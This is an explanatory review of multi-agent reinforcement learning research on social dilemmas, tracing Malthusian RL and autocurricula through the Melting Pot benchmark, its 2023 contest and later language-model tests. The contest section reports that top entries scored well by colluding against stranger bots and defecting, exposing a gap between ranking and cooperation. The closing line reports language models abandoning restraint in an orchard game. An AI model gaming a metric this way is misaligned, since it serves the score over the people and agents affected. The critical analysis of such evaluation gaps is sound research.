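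Separate networks make specialisation easier because each has to learn only one job. A species that starts with a slight preference for A gets better at eating A, which makes B more rewarding for its neighbours. When they specialise in B, the first species benefits in turn. With a single species, one network must learn both jobs and when to do each. Individuals see only part of the map, so they may not know which job is needed. With several species, migration can also adjust how many individuals do each job, so the designer does not have to choose the numbers in advance.

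Numbers could change in both arms of this comparison, so the advantage of four species comes from having separate networks and not from population pressure as such. Later work confirms that separate networks help when agents need different roles, but also shows a cost. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, tested agents in one game that rewards them for acting differently and another that rewards them for acting alike. These are the average rewards with 16 agents:

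| | Acting differently | Acting alike |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| One shared network | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| One shared network that knows which agent is acting | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Tessera and colleagues traced much of the shared network's difficulty to conflicting updates, in which training one agent for its role undoes what another has learned. They then built a shared network that generates different policy weights for each agent, and it produced about as much variety as separate networks did. Specialisation therefore does not require a separate species for each role, although the 2019 method was a simple way to get it.

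Training with more policies does not always help. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), agents played with partners from other training runs. Those trained in more varied populations did better in Overcooked, a cooking game, and in Capture the Flag. But in HarvestPatch, an apple-harvesting game, agents trained with eight different policies did no better than agents trained only with copies of themselves. Specialists can also do badly among strangers who already fill their role, a weakness that Melting Pot later penalised.

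### Two related papers from 2019

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) puts the Malthusian method into a broader theory. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that learners create for one another, so that no designer has to write the next task. In the paper's example, a player who tries to surround territory with black stones on an empty board soon finds the best solution and has nothing more to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones creates the game of Go.

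A group can face challenges from outside, as when rivals become more numerous in Malthusian reinforcement learning, or from inside, as in social dilemmas, where its members have conflicting interests. A group might solve a social dilemma by punishing members who take too much, but then it has to decide who will take on the burden of punishing them. The theory connects the commons game to the Malthusian method, but the paper has no new experiments to test it.

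According to the paper, an autocurriculum can also cycle without progress. In rock-paper-scissors, each player can keep adapting to the other without either improving. Many self-play systems avoid this by also training against older versions of themselves. In Clamity, agents that always trained in groups of 32 forgot a better policy, so constant competition does not guarantee lasting progress.

In the second paper, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a small reward network that adds to or subtracts from its reward depending on how well all the agents have recently done. They tested groups of five agents in two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest resembles the commons game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns it no reward.

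Without reward networks, groups scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When each agent had its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's success, groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Groups scored high when all five agents shared a reward network that evolved according to the group's total return. Individual networks also worked if cooperative agents played only with other cooperative agents.

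Both methods combine fast learning with slower selection, but they select for different things. In the Malthusian method, individuals move to islands where their species earns more for itself, and nothing favours an agent that gives up reward for its group. Population pressure may therefore help agents find new strategies without solving the conflict of interest in a social dilemma. Wang and colleagues instead selected reward networks for the good of the group, which made cleaning worthwhile, but their method assumes that agents know one another's rewards exactly.

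### Replications and successors

No direct replication of *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* appears to have been published by late 2026, and few later projects link population size to success in the same way. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) introduced Allelopathic Harvest, whose growth rule is inspired by Allelopathy. Its 24 agents can replant berries in five colours, and berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour. The group gains by agreeing on one colour, whereas in Allelopathy it gains by dividing into specialists. In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the number of agents doubles at each stage of training, but the designer sets the schedule.

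The idea of an autocurriculum has changed as it has spread. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses the term for methods that keep proposing worthwhile new tasks to a learner. In many of these methods, an algorithm designs the tasks, so the challenges need not come from other agents.

Other researchers have simulated populations that really grow and shrink. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents first learned to survive and attack outsiders, then to gather enough food to reproduce. A later generation supported a larger population, but its members lived shorter lives. Unlike the Malthusian agents, these agents received a reward based on the success of their genes, so they had a direct reason to increase their numbers.

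*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) came closest to testing the Malthusian claim in a commons. The researchers extended the kind of world used in the commons game to thousands of agents, which reproduce if they eat enough and die if they do not. Agents get no rewards, and their networks change only by mutation. In the run the researchers analysed most closely, the population grew until it had almost exhausted the food. Some agents then evolved to stay near a patch and let it regrow, while others travelled and ate what they found.

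This fits the claim that crowding leads to new strategies and specialisation. But the population collapsed in three of the five runs, so pressure can also destroy a group before it adapts. When Hamon and colleagues tested evolved agents in a small world, the arrival of offspring made them eat more at first, but they later slowed down again.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 agents, again without rewards. In one world, agents needed water from the sea and could find food on land. On the larger maps, agents with a built-in compass evolved in every run to make trips inland and return. This happened less reliably on small maps, where populations often died out. The researchers increased the starting population in proportion to the map's area, so these results show a benefit of scale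 rather than crowding.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, proposed combining reinforcement learning with growing populations and rewards for helping genetic relatives. They expect agents to cooperate widely while food is plentiful and to favour closer relatives as it runs short. So far, they have tested the reward only in Prisoner's Dilemmas on networks of fixed size, where agents cooperated when the benefit to a relative, weighted by relatedness, exceeded their own loss.

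## From single games to Melting Pot, a test of behaviour with strangers

After the commons paper, several researchers tried to make learning agents more cooperative by changing what rewarded them. In 2018, Edward Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave agents an aversion to inequality, an idea that economists had used to explain why people reject unfair offers:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

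Here $r_i$ is the agent's current reward, $e_i$ is a running total of its recent rewards, with older ones counting for less, and $N$ is the number of agents. The $\alpha$ term works like envy, lowering the reward of an agent that has earned less than others, and the $\beta$ term works like guilt, lowering the reward of an agent that has earned more. If three agents have recent totals of 6, 0 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the guilt term lowers the first agent's reward by 0.5/2 × (6 + 6) = 3.

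For these experiments, Hughes and colleagues introduced Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Guilt helped in this game because it gave agents that had eaten more than the others a reason to clean. In a harvesting game like the commons game, envy helped because it led agents to tag those who took too much.

The same year, Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing one another. Each agent estimated how the others would have acted if it had done something else, and it received a bonus when its actual choice changed their behaviour a lot. Groups with this bonus collected more apples in both games. However, an agent could in principle also earn the bonus by scaring others away.

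### The problem of familiar partners

In most of these experiments, researchers scored agents alongside the partners they had trained with, so a high score may show only that the agents had adapted to one another. Two agents that always pass each other on the left will never collide, but either may run into a stranger who passes on the right.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and does not know whether they will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars must therefore get along with unfamiliar drivers, including people, and behave in a way that would still work if every car did the same.

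Melting Pot tests agents for these abilities in scenarios. A scenario combines a substrate, which is the map, objects and rules of a world, with a background population of ready-made agents, or bots. The agents being tested are called the focal population. Their developers can train them in the substrate for any length of time and by any method, but never with the bots, and the agents cannot learn during the test.

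The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the agents under test:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

$N$ is the number of players, $m$ is the number of focal players, and $R_i$ is the return of player *i*. The marker $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot. If three focal players earn 10, 20 and 30, the score is 20, whatever the bots earn.

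In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots, which tests whether the focal players' way of cooperating survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal players may have to adopt the bots' conventions. Some scenarios split the players evenly. Universalization mode has no bots, and a single focal policy controls every player, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

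One Clean Up scenario puts three focal players among four bots that alternate between eating for 250 steps and cleaning for 250. An agent that permanently stops cooperating as soon as others seem selfish will do badly, because the bots start by eating. An agent does better if it cleans while the bots eat, then switches when they do.

Training new bots for an existing game takes much less work than designing a new game. Designers can reward bots directly for an event, such as cleaning the river, and combine the resulting behaviours with simple rules. This lets them test for abilities that no agent yet has. For one game, Leibo and colleagues needed partners that would guard one entrance of a shared room and leave half of its apples alone. They could not train agents to trust each other like this, so they punished bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room.

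### The first results

The 2021 version had 21 substrates for two to sixteen players and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps per agent. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents learned from their own rewards, and a prosocial version, in which agents shared rewards. For comparison, they tested agents that acted at random and "exploiters", selfish agents that had trained directly on a test scenario.

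The results for Commons Harvest: Open, a descendant of the 2017 commons game, show why tests with strangers matter. These are average returns, with ranges covering the three algorithms:

| | With training partners | With 2 greedy strangers | With 6 greedy strangers | With copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agents** | 16 | 16 | 16–17 | 16 |
| **Prosocial agents** | 51–66 | 16–25 | 6–13 | 44–66 |
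| **Exploiters** | not tested | 16 | 17 | not tested |
| **Random agents** | 30 | 10 | 2 | 30 |

Prosocial agents left enough apples to regrow and did well among themselves. But strangers ate the apples they left, and with six strangers among sixteen players, the prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones. Even the exploiters, which had practised with these same strangers, did no better than other selfish agents. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters would do better if they shared rewards with one another, so their scores are not a true upper limit.

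After about a million episodes of training, selfish agents in Melting Pot collected only about half as many apples as random ones. The 2017 agents also did worse than random at first, but they began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. The Melting Pot game has more players, its agents use different learning algorithms, and an empty site with one apple nearby regrows at a tenth of the 2017 rate. Because of these differences, the result does not refute the earlier one, but it adds to the evidence that recovery depends on the details of the game.

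Across all games, selfish agents scored higher on average than prosocial ones. In Stag Hunt, prosocial agents using one algorithm averaged 42 with their training partners, while selfish agents averaged 30. Among strangers who refused to cooperate, the prosocial agents, which had never needed to protect themselves, averaged 2 and the selfish ones 26. Sharing rewards can also make learning harder, because an agent gets rewarded for its partners' work even when it does nothing.

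Clean Up was the main exception. Selfish agents averaged 0 in training, while prosocial ones averaged between 37 and 189, depending on the algorithm. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a successful agent would have to decide when to be selfish and when to be generous. The comparison between algorithms is less reliable, since each agent type had only one training run per game and the researchers did not tune the settings.

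In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and ran each type of agent three times per game. Selfish agents again did better overall, while prosocial ones again did better in Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open. But the simplest algorithm, which had come last in 2021, now came first, probably because the researchers had added a component that adjusts for the size of rewards. Version 2.0 also introduced roles, which let players in the same game differ in what they see, can do or are rewarded for.

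### What Melting Pot took from Perolat's work

Both reports use Perolat's work, though he did not write either of them. The three Commons Harvest games adapt the apple-regrowth rule from the 2017 paper. In the Open version, anyone can reach the apples. In the Closed version, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend, as on the 2017 maps with single entrances. In the Partnership version, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together and trust each other not to take too much.

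Both reports also recommend his equality measure as a secondary score, to check whether focal agents spread benefits or harms fairly among the bots. Using the 2021 version, which treats negative returns as zero, Leibo and colleagues found that prosocial agents usually raised the bots' returns without making them less equal. In Chicken, however, the bots' returns rose substantially but became slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a generous partner.

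Perolat also co-wrote the papers behind three of the training methods that the reports list as suitable for Melting Pot. The first is the Malthusian method. The second, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds up a collection of policies. It repeatedly finds a mixture of them that would be hard to beat, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the collection. The third, $\mathrm{PSRO}_{rN}$, is a variant of PSRO for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It trains policies only against opponents they already beat or tie with, so that they develop different strengths. Neither report tested any of these methods, so it remains unclear how well agents trained with them would do among strangers.

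### Specialists and generalists

The Malthusian method encouraged species to specialise, but Melting Pot is designed to penalise a fixed division of labour. It draws each focal player independently, so a team may have too many of one specialist and none of another.

Suppose two players each get 1 point if they do different jobs and nothing otherwise. The population has one agent that always cooks and one that always serves. In training they always play together, so each scores 1. If the test instead draws each player independently, with both agents equally likely, the players do different jobs half the time and the average score is 0.5. In universalization mode both players are copies of the same agent, so they always do the same job and score 0.

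A more flexible policy avoids this problem if the game has many rounds. Each agent picks a job at random each round until the two agents' jobs differ, then keeps its job. On average they waste one round, so over 100 rounds they score about 0.99 per round. The policy also works with copies of the same agent, if they make their random choices independently, and with a stranger who can do only one job.

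Independent sampling does less harm in large groups. If half of a population specialises in one job and half in another, the chance that 16 independently drawn agents all have the same job is 1 in 32,768. Universalization, in which copies of a single agent fill every place, is still a problem. In a Melting Pot game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one algorithm's agents averaged 238 in training and between 139 and 178 with bots, but only 1.5 under universalization.

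Specialisation makes sense when one designer controls the whole group. A warehouse operator can decide how many robots of each kind to use, and agents that each learn one job may learn it faster and do it better. The carmaker cannot control who meets whom, and a fleet that depends on the right mix of cars could fail when one kind is missing. Melting Pot is therefore a fair test for the carmaker, but it may undervalue a good team of specialists for the warehouse.

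Roles only partly ease the conflict. If version 2.0 assigns one player to cook and the other to serve, a population can have a separate policy for each role, and the pair scores 1 again. But then the game's designer has divided the work. Malthusian species start with the same options and discover the division themselves, and roles do not preserve that kind of division. In Allelopathic Harvest, another Melting Pot game, a player's role determines which colour of berry it prefers, not which job it does.

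Melting Pot also allows agents to divide work during the test, as the winning entry in a 2023 contest did in Clean Up. Its agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest of the line became harvesters. A cleaner switched to harvesting if it had seen no dirt for a while or if enough other players were in the water. Every agent followed the same rules, so it did not matter which ones the test picked. The entry shows that a flexible division of labour can work, but a programmer wrote its rules by hand, so it does not show that agents can learn one.

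### Whether the scores measure cooperation

The contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used four Melting Pot games. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 scenarios they could not study in advance. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents. The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they define as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare". But they ranked each team only by its own agents' returns.

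Teams with high scores often left the bots with low returns. The winning agents cooperated with each other against strangers. In Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls for reward, they began with a fixed series of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an outsider. One video shows two agents from the same team eliminating the only bot and then sharing the territory. In the contest's Prisoner's Dilemma game, the winning agents preferred to collect red resources, which stand for defection.

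Agents can score higher by defecting in some scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that meets a cooperator earns more by defecting, although this lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4. In 2021, selfish agents visiting a population of unconditional cooperators averaged between 21 and 31, while prosocial agents averaged about 6. One of the contest's practice scenarios also placed agents among unconditional cooperators, where a high score is a sign that an agent adapts well to strangers, but not that it treats them well.

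Agapiou and colleagues had already described two other problems with the scores. The per-capita return ignores how rewards are shared out, so agents that take turns in a Commons Harvest: Closed room get no credit for being fairer than agents that shut others out. The rescaled scores can also mislead. In Coins, where a player loses 2 points when the other player takes their coin, random agents did so badly that all the trained agents appeared to do well, even though none had learned to cooperate.

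Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to separate cooperative abilities from general competence. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated its strength $\theta_j$ in each ability and a base rate $\rho$ for scenarios that did not require that ability. The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying one factor per ability:

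$$\Lambda = \prod_j \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario requires ability } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Higher-ranked entries had higher base rates, meaning they did particularly well in situations that did not require the listed abilities. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. This supports the suspicion that the ranking partly rewarded something other than cooperation.

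The estimates are rough, however. The model predicted some entries' scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues left those entries out when comparing abilities. They also used only seven of the sixteen labels, dropping duplicates and any label associated with higher scores. The labels reflect what the organisers thought each scenario required, so an agent might do well in a scenario by other means.

Trivedi and colleagues say they should have ranked teams separately in each game, since the top two did very well in some and badly in others. They also recommend several measures of welfare, including the bots' returns. Leibo and colleagues had proposed these returns as a secondary score in 2021, but the contest did not use them for its ranking. Including them would have made it harder to win by attacking strangers. How much a good agent should give up for others would still depend on the purpose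 of the test.

### Faster games and language models

Melting Pot takes a lot of computing power, which limits who can use it. *SocialJax* provides nine similar games that run on graphics processors and train agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot on the same machine. It also counts particular behaviours, such as how much of the river agents clean, and uses Schelling diagrams, as Perolat and colleagues did in 2017, to check that each game is a social dilemma. The behaviour counts can mislead. The one for Commons Harvest, the number of apples left, is high even when agents are so restrained that they hardly eat.

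The *SocialJax* experiments also refine the 2021 finding about Clean Up. Agents that learned only from their own rewards again scored 0, and those that shared all rewards equally scored 970. Agents did best, with 1,780, when another agent's apple counted half as much as their own. Partial sharing probably works better because it gives agents a reason to clean while still letting them learn which of their own actions lead to rewards. But these agents trained together, so their scores do not show how they would treat strangers.

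Other researchers have used Melting Pot's games without its tests. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that communicate, used one reward for the whole group to train and score agents in four of the games, and left out the scenarios with bots. This is a reasonable way to study teamwork, but good results are weak evidence of how agents would behave with strangers, which Melting Pot was built to test.

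The contest's successor uses language-model agents that interact through text in a simulator called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps Melting Pot's premise that a test of cooperation should include unfamiliar partners. Guo and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, an orchard game with a mixed team of five language models, in which even the most restrained model gave up its restraint.
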